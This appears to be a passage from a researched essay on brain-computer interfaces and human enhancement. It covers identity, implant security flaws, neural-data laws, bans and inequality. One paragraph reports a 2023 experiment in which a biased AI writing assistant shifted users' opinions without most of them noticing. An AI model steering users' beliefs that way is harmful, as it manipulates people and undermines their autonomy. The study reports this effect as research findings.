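Ordinary life changes people too. Egan's narrator reflects that his earlier selves are as good as dead, and that this hardly bothers him. If a woman of fifty can be the same person she was at ten, despite losing most of the memories and opinions she had then, people must be able to survive a great deal of change. Schneider partly agrees. She suggests that enhancements that mimic how the brain naturally changes should be safe on a psychological view, as long as people normally survive from one moment to the next.

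That is a good defence of modest enhancement. It is less helpful to someone who wants to become superintelligent, because no one has ever grown up to have such a mind. A child also becomes an adult in a way the brain evolved to allow, whereas a chip might give someone a motive or a way of thinking that no human has had.

Some technology could even make people more connected to their past. Turner and Schneider discuss lifelogs, which record a person's experiences from their own point of view, sometimes with a small camera worn around the neck. Someone with Alzheimer's disease could use one to recover lost memories. In the example above, a memory aid that cut the yearly loss from 5 percent to 2 percent would leave 75 percent of the original traits after 14 years, instead of 49 percent.

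But a lifelog can also arrange its pictures into a story. Philosophers such as Marya Schechtman and Anthony Rudd hold that being the same person over time depends partly on understanding one's life as a connected narrative. Turner and Schneider worry that if software does the connecting, the result may be closer to biography than autobiography. They leave open whether that would weaken identity, since a person might accept the software's story as their own, much as people accept their parents' stories about their early childhood.

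Turner and Schneider advise adding to the brain rather than replacing it, and avoiding even additions that change a person too much. They also want sellers to tell customers about the philosophical dispute, as doctors explain the risks of a drug. This is sensible, though a customer who learned that philosophers disagree would still have to choose. Every brain implant in use today fits the advice to add rather than replace, since none aims to take over a healthy part of the mind.

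Schneider thinks the risk may be worth taking if the alternative is bad enough. She told Horgan that if she were going to die of a brain tumour within a month, she might try some brain chips and hope to be lucky. Someone who believes that AI will soon kill everyone who hasn't merged could reason the same way. Without such a threat, Schneider would choose slow, biological enhancements that protect the brain and avoid sudden changes in her abilities.

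Someone trying to keep pace with AI doesn't have time to take the precaution of changing slowly. In 2008, Schneider illustrated gradual enhancement with a person who gets an internet connection in the retina in 2025, becomes posthuman by 2060, and matches superintelligent AI by 2600. The dates are only illustrative, but if McConaghy is right that superintelligence will arrive by early 2034, a person who wanted to match it when it arrived would have to fit those 575 years of change into about seven.

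## Hacking, privacy and who is in control

A person could survive merging with a machine and still lose control of their mind to whoever runs the software. In Naam's *Crux*, Kade has that control because his access codes open every mind carrying his version of Nexus, according to Publishers Weekly's *Crux*. By then, more than a million people are using the drug. American officials torture Kade's captured friends Rangan and Ilya for the codes, but he has changed them and the two no longer know them, as angelablackwell (2013) explains in *The Exploding Spaceship Release Day Edition Reviewing Crux by Ramez Naam*.

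### Anyone who can repair an implant can misuse it

To free someone who is under remote control, Kade has to get into their brain and change what the software is doing, just as the attacker did. A password can't limit that access to people with good motives.

Real implants have this problem too. If an implant stays in the head for decades, its software will need corrections, so the maker needs a way to change it. Otherwise, a dangerous fault might remain until surgeons remove the implant. But a dishonest employee, a thief who steals the maker's keys or a government that orders the maker to help could use the same access to change the software.

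In the afterword, as quoted by a reader on LibraryThing, Naam says he based Kade's back door on "a very real hack" by Ken Thompson, who co-invented the Unix operating system. Thompson explained the hack in a 1984 lecture. A compiler is a program that translates the readable code programmers write into instructions a computer can run. Thompson altered a compiler so that it added a secret way in whenever it translated the Unix login program. He also made it recognize the code for a compiler, so that it passed both tricks on to every new compiler it translated. He could then delete the tricks from the readable code, and someone who checked every line would find nothing wrong. Naam believed this back door was in every copy of Unix for several years, though Thompson's accounts suggest it spread much less widely.

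Publishing the code for Nexus 5, as Kade does, doesn't prove it is safe, because users also have to trust the tools that built it. Specialists can build the same code with independent tools and compare the results, but most users would have to trust the specialists.

A maker could also split the key, so that the company, a hospital and the patient all had to approve a change. That would stop someone like Kade from acting alone. But it would slow urgent repairs, and a patient whose implant is malfunctioning may be unable to approve anything.

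### What security researchers have found

In a 2008 laboratory test, Daniel Halperin, Kevin Fu and colleagues used radio signals to read the patient information stored on a commercial heart defibrillator and to change its treatment settings. In 2017 the FDA announced a software update for about 465,000 American pacemakers because someone nearby with the right equipment might have been able to reprogram them. The agency knew of no patient who had been harmed. The update required a visit to a clinic and carried a very small risk of making the pacemaker malfunction.

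Brain devices have had similar weaknesses. Eduard Marin and colleagues at KU Leuven reported in 2018 that a brain stimulator already on the market did not properly check who was sending it commands. In 2012 Ivan Martinovic and colleagues studied a cheap gaming headset that reads brain signals but does not stimulate the brain. They showed volunteers pictures of things like bank cards, digits and faces, and looked for the brain response that occurs about a third of a second after a person sees something meaningful. This reduced the researchers' uncertainty about the volunteers' private information by roughly 15 to 40 percent compared with guessing. That is far short of reading a PIN, but a device more capable than a gaming headset might reveal more.

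An intruder could make a stimulator cause pain or stop working. Neither an intruder nor the maker can plant a belief, because nobody knows which pattern of brain activity to write. Sutskever hopes for a link good enough to give people an AI system's understanding, but such a link would remove that protection.

Since 2023, a company applying to sell an internet-capable medical device in the United States has had to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws, along with a list of the device's software. For experimental implants such as Neuralink's, the FDA instead recommends a shorter set of security documents. Headsets sold for meditation or games usually don't count as medical devices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue companies that treat neural data unfairly or deceptively, but only case by case, as Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier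 in data privacy*.

### Who wrote the sentence

Bradford Smith, one of Neuralink's first patients, has ALS and can't speak. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that he was using an AI chatbot to help him write, and had tried software that listened to a conversation and offered him replies in a copy of his old voice. When a friend wanted gift ideas for a girlfriend who loved horses, Smith chose the reply that suggested a bouquet of carrots, which he found creative and funny.

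Smith chose the joke but didn't think of it. If the software offers four replies, picking one conveys two bits of information. Ten words of typed English carry about 50 bits, so the software would supply nearly all the information in a ten-word reply. This helps someone who would otherwise fall silent while the conversation moved on, but it works less well if his friends want to know what he thinks.

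Smith knew where the carrots came from, but Card's participant cannot always tell which words came from his decoder, and neither can a listener. The decoder fills gaps inside a sentence he is trying to say. Zohny and Savulescu imagine a harder case, in which Sarah has trained a decoder to recognize the brain activity that goes with "I love you" and send the words to her partner in her cloned voice. If the decoder sends them when the thought only crosses her mind, it is doubtful that she has told her partner anything, because people can normally hold back what they say. The same is true of promising, apologizing and consenting. A decoder should therefore wait until the user deliberately tries to speak.

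Asking the user to approve each sentence would be safer still. At 56 words per minute, a ten-word sentence takes about 11 seconds, so taking two more seconds to read and approve it would reduce the rate to about 47 words per minute. That delay seems worthwhile for a bank transfer or a medical decision, but tiresome in casual conversation.

The user's approval also affects who is to blame for errors. Suppose a decoder drops the "not" from "I did not sign it". A user who read the sentence and approved it bears some responsibility, like someone who misses an autocorrect mistake. If the device spoke before the user could check, most of the blame belongs to the company that chose speed over checking. To settle such disputes, the device could record what it decoded from the brain signals before the language model revised the sentence. But that record would contain things the user decided not to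 say, which are among the things they would most want to keep private.

An AI assistant's suggestions can also change what the writer believes. In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Those given an AI assistant that favoured one side leaned towards that side in their posts and in a later survey. Most of them didn't notice the bias, even though they could see the suggestions on the screen.

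### Influence that arrives as one's own thought

A person can't detect brain stimulation by looking at a screen. In 1998 Itzhak Fried and colleagues described a 16-year-old girl with epilepsy who laughed and felt amused whenever they stimulated a particular spot in her brain. She gave a reason each time. Once it was a picture of a horse, and another time she told the doctors, "you guys are just so funny". In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated a different region in patients who were awake during surgery, and they felt a strong wish to move. With more current, the patients believed they had moved, although their muscles showed no activity.

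People therefore can't rely on introspection to detect this kind of influence. Comparing how they are with the device on and off works better. Mariska Mantione and colleagues reported in 2014 on a Dutch man treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder with deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes far inside the brain deliver regular pulses. Some months later he developed a passion for Johnny Cash, whose music had never meant much to him. Whenever the batteries ran down, he went back to the Rolling Stones and Dutch songs.

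Turning a device off is a good test as long as its effect ends when the power does. The test would reveal much less about an exocortex that had been training its owner's brain for years, because what the brain had learned would remain. The owner might also need the exocortex to judge the result. Old diaries and candid friends would help, but they can only show that the owner has changed, and people also change their minds for good reasons.

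### Whether stimulation changes personality

The man's taste in music is a small and fairly clear case, but larger claims about personality are disputed. In 2006 Michael Schüpbach and colleagues reported on 29 people with Parkinson's disease who had received deep brain stimulation. They moved much better afterwards, but many had trouble adjusting, and one said she felt like a machine and had lost her passion. A Dutch patient described by Albert Leentjens and colleagues in 2004 was manic when his stimulator was on and bedridden when it was off. Doctors asked him to choose between the two while it was off and his judgement was sound, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

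Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen later reviewed the claim that deep brain stimulation changes personality. They found that ethicists had built a large literature on very little evidence, much of it from single cases. Apparent changes in personality often have other possible explanations. Parkinson's disease itself alters mood, and doctors usually reduce patients' medication after the operation, which can make them apathetic. People who have been ill for years may find that their marriage was organized around the illness.

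Effects that come and go with the current, like the mania and the Johnny Cash records, are hard to explain in these ways. Stimulation can clearly change some people's moods and desires, but nobody has shown that it commonly gives them a different character. This is only mildly reassuring about merging, because the doctors were trying to treat a tremor or an obsession and leave the rest of the person alone, while an enhancement meant to make someone think like an AI system would change their thinking on purpose.

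### When the maker goes away

More than 350 blind people received retinal implants from the American company Second Sight. A camera on a pair of glasses sent signals to electrodes in the eye, which made the user see spots of light. The company stopped making the implant in 2019 and nearly went out of business the following year. In 2022 IEEE Spectrum reported that users could no longer count on repairs or replacement parts. One user, Ross Doerr, needed a brain scan and couldn't get the company to tell him whether the scan was safe with his implant.

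Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, lost a brain implant that worked. She had received it in a trial of a NeuroVista device that monitored her brain activity and used coloured lights on a handheld unit to warn her when a seizure was likely. She could take medication in time, and she felt confident enough to go out alone. She said that she and the device had become one. Then NeuroVista ran out of money, and the trial's doctors advised participants to have their implants removed. Leggett and her husband offered to remortgage their house to buy hers. She was the last to give it up, and years later she still grieved for it.

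Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and the neurologist Mark Cook argued in 2023 that removing such a device against someone's wishes might violate their human rights. Clark and Chalmers's account of Otto's notebook supports their argument, because Leggett carried the device everywhere, trusted it and acted on it. But an implant can cause an infection or fail, and nobody was left to maintain hers. A right to keep the device would have helped her little unless someone had to pay for its maintenance. Regulators could require companies to set aside money for this before the first operation and to give their designs to another firm if they close.

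Leggett's device gave her very little information, only which light was on. People can evidently come to depend on an implant long before it makes them a match for AI. Musk wanted merging to prevent a few companies from monopolizing intelligence, but a person with an implant depends on one company for part of their mind.

### Laws on neural data

Most of the new laws deal with privacy. Neural data are recordings of a person's nervous system and inferences drawn from them, though many laws define the term more narrowly.

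In 2021 Chile became the first country to require in its constitution that the law especially protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a senator who had championed the change, later bought a headset from Emotiv, the company whose device Martinovic had tested. Emotiv stored his brain data on its servers, and he couldn't export his recordings without paying for a licence. Emotiv argued that he had agreed to its terms and that it kept the data in anonymized form, but in August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data and told the authorities to review the device.

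Six US states had passed laws on neural data by September 2026. The details below come mainly from Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026), LexisNexis' *Legislation regulating neural data picks up steam*, Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) and Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026).

| State | Passed | Main features |
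|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 2024 | Applies when companies use the data to identify someone |
| California | 2024 | People can limit how companies use the data; leaves out inferences from other kinds of data |
| Montana | 2025 | Extends a law on genetic privacy |
| Connecticut | 2025 | Central nervous system only |
| Vermont | 2026 | Requires consent; central nervous system only; starts in 2028 |
| Delaware | 2026 | Requires consent; covers some inferences from other data; starts in 2027 |

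The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord. A wristband like Meta's, which picks up signals on their way to the hand, would probably fall outside the Vermont definition, even though it can record what someone is about to type.

Under Vermont's law, even if a customer agrees, a company may use neural data only in ways that are reasonably necessary for the purpose it collected them for. According to Cooley, a company could probably not sell recordings from a meditation headband to advertisers based on a general agreement. Whether it could use them to train its own AI is less clear. That question matters for any close link between a brain and a computer, because the decoder has to keep learning from its user.

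The law also largely misses the people most closely linked to machines. It applies to companies that handle the sensitive data of at least 3,000 Vermont consumers, offer the personal data of at least 3,000 for sale, or handle the personal data of at least 35,000, while Neuralink has only about 30 participants worldwide. Medical privacy and research rules protect many patients instead, but ordinary customers have less protection. A 2024 study by the Neurorights Foundation found that two thirds of the consumer companies it surveyed allowed themselves to share data with third parties, according to LAist's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?*.

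California has gone further in the workplace. On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883, a bill on surveillance at work, according to *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). HR Dive reports that it bars employers from using AI tools to collect workers' neural data or monitor their emotional state, with an exception for safety. That exception could grow. Mining and trucking companies already use headbands to detect tiredness, and the researcher Alexander Kies told LAist that he expects employers to start with that use and move on to using the data in management decisions. Newsom vetoed a categorical ban on selling sensitive personal data, calling it "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

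No federal law deals specifically with neural data. The MIND Act, which Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey proposed in September 2025, would have the FTC study the subject and recommend rules.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. It is non-binding (UN News, 2025) and covers manipulation as well as privacy. Its proposals include bans on the manipulative use of neural data in systems that recommend content and on marketing to people while they sleep, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*.

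### Whether the mind needs new rights

Privacy laws limit what companies may do with data they read from a brain. They do little about what a device writes to one, which is the greater danger in a merger. A second Vermont bill would have prohibited devices from bypassing a person's conscious decisions without consent, but legislators removed that part. The version they passed, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights* (2026), recognizes a right to protection from unauthorized changes to "mental functions critical to personality" but contains no penalty for making them.

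Rights of this kind are often called neurorights. Critics such as the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz object that they duplicate rights people already have. International law protects privacy and bodily integrity, and protects freedom of thought absolutely. If every new technology brings its own rights, each right may come to count for less. The UN Human Rights Council has likewise stressed applying "the existing human rights framework" to neurotechnology, but also noted that the technology may lack adequate regulation.

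Chile's case partly supports the critics. The court relied on older rights as well as the new clause, and a good ordinary privacy law could have got Girardi's data deleted. The Neurorights Foundation (2022), which campaigns for the new rights, complains that existing frameworks for neurotechnology are all "soft law", which nobody can enforce. Vermont's list of rights cannot be enforced either.

Still, it can be unclear how old rights apply to new cases. dpa-AFX's *As Brain Data Could Be Used In Court, UN Calls For Limits* (2026) reports a UN warning that signals from a gaming headset could one day become evidence against its owner. American courts can't force defendants to testify against themselves, but they can order a blood test. Police would obtain a brain recording much as they obtain a blood sample, but the recording might reveal the kind of information that testimony does. Courts or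 legislators will have to decide which similarity matters more, and could do so by clarifying the existing right.

Another objection is that singling out neural data is a mistake. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, Daniel Solove (2026) argues that AI can infer a great deal about people's mental activity from non-neural data. Nita Farahany, who advises legislators on mental privacy, told LAist that keystrokes, social media and heart rate currently reveal more about workers than brain data do. Delaware's law partly addresses this objection by covering inferences.

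The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) proposes regulating what people do with brain data, partly so that the rules don't hinder basic research. This would deal better with an employer who guesses a worker's mood from her typing. But it does less about brain data that companies already hold, which people can't change as they would a stolen password. Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's law, asked KFF Health News what someone might be able to read five years from now in data collected today.

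## Bans, inequality and the pressure to be enhanced

Laws on neural data let people use brain interfaces but restrict what companies do with the recordings, whereas the Chandler Act in Naam's novels bans the interfaces. Its enforcers think anyone who can program a brain endangers everybody, while Kade and his friends want everyone to have Nexus. People outside fiction defend both positions.

### The case for access and the case for a ban

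Naam mostly sides with access. "The most important questions in technology are choice and access," he told The Kurzweil Library. In *Why I Wrote More Than Human*, Naam (2005) conceded that altering people's minds and bodies would cause problems, but he expected enhancement to solve more problems than it created and a ban to create more than it solved. His characters also have a political motive because, according to Reason, they worry that governments could abuse Nexus.

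In *Against Unrestricted Human Enhancement* (2008), the philosophers Lin and Allhoff examine the arguments in Naam's *More Than Human*. They reject his case for having no restrictions, but they don't call for a ban. Naam argues, for example, that nobody can stop research on enhancement without also stopping research on healing. Lin and Allhoff reply that a law can restrict how people use the results, just as sports bodies ban steroids that doctors prescribe. Sports bodies can enforce that ban by testing athletes, but it would be harder to enforce a similar rule for an implant that restores speech, because a later software update could turn it into an enhancement.

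Naam also argues that individuals, not the state, should decide what happens to their own minds and bodies. Lin and Allhoff answer that rules can increase freedom. Traffic laws, for example, let people drive faster because they can predict what other drivers will do.

The crimes in the novels give a better reason for restriction. A criminal who takes control of a Nexus user can make him shoot someone who never chose to take the drug, and giving users choice and access does not protect that person. But Boing Boing points out that the fictional ban treats scientists the same as slavers and terrorists. A narrower law could punish people who take over minds and require security tests before anyone released new software. The Chandler Act made such tests less likely because it drove Kade's research into secrecy, where nobody independent could check it.

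### Drug laws and device laws

Naam compares a ban on enhancement to the American War on Drugs, which failed to stop drug use, raised prices and led users to share needles. Lin and Allhoff reply that laws against murder and speeding don't stop everyone either. Their reply doesn't address Naam's other point, that prohibition makes drugs more dangerous for the people who still take them.

Whether a ban reduces harm depends on how many people it deters and what happens to the rest. To use invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people would get a legal implant and it would seriously injure 1 in 100, or 10 people. If a ban deters 900 of them and the other 100 go to unlicensed surgeons who seriously injure 1 in 5, then 20 people are injured instead of 10.

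Governments could enforce a ban on today's implants more easily than a ban on drugs, because an implant requires a manufacturer, an operating theatre and a neurosurgeon who could lose their licence. They would lose that advantage with a drink like Nexus, which people could take without surgery.

The United States has no Chandler Act, but its rules keep implants like Neuralink's away from healthy people. Until the FDA approves such a device, people can get one only in a trial, and Silverman notes that even a successful trial wouldn't guarantee approval. Patients with ALS can weigh the dangers of brain surgery against the chance to communicate, but healthy volunteers have much less to gain, so an ethics committee has little reason to approve the surgery for them.

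Some people will go abroad to avoid restrictions. Phil Kennedy is a neurologist whose work with a paralysed patient helped inspire *More Than Human*. He wanted to study speech but could no longer get permission to implant his electrodes in new patients, so in 2014 he paid a surgeon in Belize to put them in his own healthy brain. MIT Technology Review reported the following year that he temporarily lost the ability to speak, and that surgeons later removed the electronics because the wound wouldn't close. His case supports Naam's claim that determined people get around restrictions, but the complications also show why the restrictions exist.

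Once the FDA approves a device, American doctors may generally use it for purposes the agency never considered. Issues in Science and Technology's *Ambiguities in Neurotech Regulation* warns that regulators have no option between banning a device and leaving its use to doctors. Congress created one in December 2022, when it let the FDA ban a device for particular uses. But the agency must show deception or an unreasonable risk of injury, so it could not ban a safe implant merely because it gave rich lawyers an advantage in court.

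In *Who, If Not the FDA, Should Regulate Implantable Brain-Computer Interface Devices?* (2021), Binkley, Politz and Green argue that the FDA should judge safety and effectiveness but leave value judgements about enhancement to others. The legal scholar Hank Greely told *Communications of the ACM* that implants are still too rare to need new laws. In the same article, Judy Illes, a professor of neurology, prefers that the professions regulate themselves. Self-regulation may be enough while surgeons treat only the sick, but once healthy customers start paying for operations, surgeons will have a financial interest in the rules they write.

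### Why people might enhance against their wishes

People may also enhance themselves simply because others do. Suppose Ana and Ben compete for the same promotions. The first number in each pair below is how well Ana does, and the second is how well Ben does.

| | Ben doesn't enhance | Ben enhances |
|---|---|---|
| Ana doesn't enhance | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ana enhances | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Ben doesn't enhance, Ana gets 4 by enhancing and 3 by not enhancing. If he does, she gets 2 by enhancing and 1 by not enhancing. Whatever Ben does, Ana is better off enhancing, and the same is true of him. So both enhance and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if neither had enhanced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, which Naam discussed with Danaylov in *Ramez Naam on Nexus* (2013).

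The numbers follow if anyone who enhances loses 1 in money and risk, and a person who is ahead gains 2 while the other loses 2. When both enhance, neither is ahead and each loses 1. A fine of more than 1 for enhancing would solve the problem, because each would then do better by abstaining, whatever the other did.

Enhancement can also have benefits that don't depend on being ahead. For example, an enhanced researcher might find a cure that either person might need. Suppose each enhancement helps both people by an amount g. If both enhance, each gets 2 + 2g. This is more than the 3 each gets without enhancement if g is above 0.5, so a ban would then make them both worse off. But someone who refuses while the other enhances gets 1 + g, which is more than 3 only if g is above 2. If g is 1, two people who enhance get 4 each, while a lone refuser gets 2, which is less than they would get under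 a ban.

Being tall is mostly a competitive advantage, since nobody would see better at a concert if the whole audience grew by ten centimetres. Resistance to infection, by contrast, also protects other people. The philosopher Allen Buchanan stresses that some abilities, such as literacy, become more valuable to each person as more people acquire them. A brain link might work like this, as telephones did, but people without one would then be left out of more and more conversations.

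For someone who wants to keep pace with AI, g would have to include how much enhancement helped people stay useful or in control. No current implant helps with either.

### Armies and national plans

A fine works only if some authority can impose it on everyone. Lin and Allhoff consider the objection that rich people would travel to countries without restrictions. They answer that this is an argument for global restrictions, but admit that countries probably couldn't introduce them all at once. Governments that fear falling behind a rival also have a reason not to try.

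The French defence ministry's ethics committee gave this reason in 2020, when it approved research on enhancing soldiers. It ruled out changes that would threaten a soldier's free will or return to civilian life. The minister, Florence Parly, said France would accept Iron Man's armour but not Spider-Man's genetic mutation. In 2021, a joint British and German military study, *Human Augmentation*, suggested that governments might have a moral obligation to enhance people to protect them from new threats. DARPA had a similar motive for its programme on wearable brain interfaces.

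Soldiers would find it hard to refuse enhancement. American military pilots have taken stimulants on long missions for decades, officially by choice, but a pilot who declines may not be allowed to fly the mission. An implant could have more serious consequences, because it could stay in the soldier's head after discharge, when the army no longer had a reason to maintain it.

China has the most ambitious national plan for brain interfaces. Beijing Review's *China's brain-computer interface sector achieves accelerating progress* (2026) reports that the country's plan for 2026 to 2030 treats them as a future source of economic growth. Seven government bodies aim for major technical breakthroughs by 2027 and a brain-interface industry among the world's strongest by 2030. The market is still expected to be small in 2028, at 6.14 billion yuan, or about $900 million.

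In March 2026 China became the first country to approve an implanted brain-computer interface for general sale. The device, NEO, reads a paralysed person's attempt to grasp something and moves an air-powered glove on their hand. Its electrodes rest on the membrane around the brain, according to *In a First, China Approves Brain Implant for Commercial Use* (Isaacs-Thomas, 2026), though Beijing Review calls the device invasive. Patients must be between 18 and 60 and have partial paralysis from a neck injury. By June, sixteen patients had received another Chinese implant, Beinao-1. That month, China Daily's *Homegrown BCI system set to expand* (2026) described plans for 36 implantations during the year and pilot use in leading hospitals in 2027.

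These are medical programmes, and they give healthy people no more access than the American rules do. But Chinese ethics guidelines from February 2024, reported by Wired, allow limited work on non-medical uses such as improving attention and memory, if regulation is strict and the benefits are clear. The United States also suspects China of military aims. In December 2021 its Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences, citing biotechnology work that included "purported brain-control weaponry", which it didn't describe. Such suspicion can keep the two countries competing even if neither has anything that works.

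### Who could afford it

In *Re-Wiring the Brain*, Naam asked whether complexity would keep implants expensive or their prices would fall like those of other electronics. Phones became cheap because factories could make them by the billion, but an implant also needs an operation, check-ups, repairs and perhaps another operation to remove it.

Suppose an implant costs $10,000, surgery costs $30,000, and upkeep costs $2,000 a year for twenty years, a total of $80,000. If the price of the device halves every two years, it will cost about $300 after a decade, but with surgery and upkeep unchanged, the total will still be about $70,000. Cochlear implants have been on sale since the 1980s, and in the United States they still cost tens of thousands of dollars with surgery. Robots might make brain surgery cheaper, and an implant taken as a nasal spray or a drink would not require surgery.

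Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Neuralink hoped to operate on 20,000 people a year by 2031, at around $50,000 each. At that rate, Neuralink would take 50 years to reach even the first million users that McConaghy's plan needs.

Insurance can spread the cost for patients. Conventus Law's *China Clears World's First Invasive Brain-Computer Interface For Commercial Use* describes NEO's approval as a step into "reimbursable medical practice". China Daily's *Shanghai's invasive BMI medical device gets nod* (2026) reports that NEO's maker wants to cut manufacturing costs so that patients can afford it. Insurers have much less reason to pay for a healthy person's enhancement, so early buyers would mostly be rich. If the enhancement raised their earnings, they could afford the next one before other people had the first.

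Public funding could prevent unequal access to implants, as it did with schooling. It would also increase the pressure on people who didn't want an implant, since they could no longer say they couldn't afford one.

### What would happen to the unenhanced

A large enough gap in ability might threaten the idea that people are moral equals. In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), Buchanan argues that it need not, because he thinks moral status works like a threshold. Anyone who can reason about what to do and answer for it has full status, and being better at these things doesn't raise that status. For example, judges don't treat a brilliant surgeon as having a greater right to life than her less brilliant patient.

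The philosopher Nicholas Agar suspects that there may be a higher threshold of moral status that people cannot recognize, much as a sheep cannot understand why people count for more than sheep. Beings above it might sacrifice ordinary people for important purposes, as scientists sacrifice animals in medical research. Agar concludes that creating such beings would be wrong. His comparison has a weakness, because people, unlike sheep, can argue for their own rights, although that would help only if the enhanced were willing to listen.

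A more practical danger is that ordinary adults could lose the right to run their own affairs, even if nobody has a higher moral status. The philosopher Daniel Wikler points out that the law gives adults this right if they are competent, and that competence depends on how difficult their affairs are. An enhanced majority might design contracts, tax rules and medical choices to suit its own abilities. Ordinary adults might then struggle with them so badly that the majority appointed guardians for them, sincerely believing this was for their own good.

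Buchanan also worries that the unenhanced could lose their place in the economy, but he prefers spreading useful enhancements quickly to banning them. That is a good answer for people who want an enhancement but can't afford it. People who refuse one would need something else, such as a right to simple contracts and human assistance. AI systems could provide some of that assistance, but they would also make it easier for employers to do without the people who need it.

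### Whether enhancement is wrong in itself

Cheap, safe enhancement for everyone would remove most of these objections, but the philosopher Michael Sandel would still object. In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), he argues that people should appreciate their talents as gifts they did not fully earn. He thinks the wish to control everything about ourselves and our children damages this attitude. It also weakens solidarity, because successful people who see their abilities as achievements rather than partly luck may feel less obligation to help others.

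The argument is more convincing about parents who design a child than about an adult who chooses an implant for herself. Talents that a person buys also depend on luck, since she has to be born where she can get them. Sandel accepts medicine because it restores natural abilities instead of overriding them, so he needs a line between therapy and enhancement. Lin and Allhoff mention the philosopher Norman Daniels's proposal to count treatment as therapy if it restores or preserves normal functioning for the species. By that standard, a drug that gave an eighty-year-old the memory of a thirty-year-old might be an enhancement, though most people would probably call it medicine.

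In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that equal rights rest on a nature that all humans share, and that changing this nature could destroy the basis for those rights. He describes it as a combination of reason, emotion and moral choice that no single trait captures, which makes it hard to tell which enhancements would damage it. Naam appeals to human nature to defend enhancement, saying that people have always tried to become faster, stronger and smarter. Lin and Allhoff object that people have always fought wars too, so a habit's age doesn't justify it. The same objection applies to Fukuyama, because the fact that people have a certain nature doesn't show that they ought to keep it.

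The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suspect that many objections to enhancement come from a bias towards whatever already exists. Their reversal test (2006) is to ask anyone who thinks that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences whether lowering it would have good ones. Someone who rejects both changes must explain why the present level is the best. If the person can't, Bostrom and Ord suggest that the objection merely reflects attachment to the status quo.

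They add a second test for people who answer that any change is risky. Suppose a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and doctors prevent this with a treatment that permanently raises it by the same amount. Years later the chemical disappears, so people will become cleverer than before. Few would want to damage their brains to stay at the old level. If so, fear of change can't be the whole reason for opposing enhancement.

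The tests concern consequences, so they don't apply to the objection that enhancement violates a duty. A person can also reasonably oppose change in both directions if evolution has balanced a trait against others, or if moving to a new level would be dangerous. The tests suit traits that can increase or decrease, like intelligence. Connecting a brain to an AI system has no obvious reverse, so someone who opposes it needn't explain why people now have exactly the right amount of connection.

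People may also be unable to judge the result fairly. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford argues that radical enhancement would change the standards by which people later judged it. Enhanced people might be happy with their choice because it had changed what makes them happy. But unenhanced people hold their values partly because they are unenhanced, so neither group's judgment can settle whether enhancement was a good choice.

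Religious critics often add that people have no right to redesign life. DC Examiner's hostile *Book Review of More Than Human by Ramez Naam* (2005) described Naam as a "true believer" in a quasi-religion of science. The Vatican's *Dignitas Personae* (2008), which is about genes rather than implants, accepts gene therapy on a patient's body cells in principle but rejects genetic engineering for non-medical purposes. It warns that people who try to create a new type of human being are trying to take the place of their Creator, and that such engineering would stigmatize those who lack the favoured traits. People who aren't religious can share the worry about stigma. According to Newsweek, Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI.

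### How many people want it

Most Americans say they don't want a brain implant for enhancement. In November 2021 the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 adults about computer chips that would let people process information faster and more accurately. Only 13 percent thought widespread use would be good for society, while 56 percent thought it would be bad. About 20 percent would want a chip themselves, and 78 percent would not. Yet 77 percent favoured using implants to help paralysed people move, so the respondents mostly objected to enhancement rather than to chips in the brain.

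Survey results depend heavily on wording. In 2020 the security company Kaspersky reported that 63 percent of people surveyed in 16 countries would consider improving their bodies with technology. That question covered far more than brain chips, and many respondents were mainly interested in better health. Respondents to both surveys had to answer without having seen such a product work.

In the Pew survey, 60 percent expected people to feel pressure to get the chips if they became common. That pressure could start without a majority having them, since 20 percent of American adults is about 50 million people.
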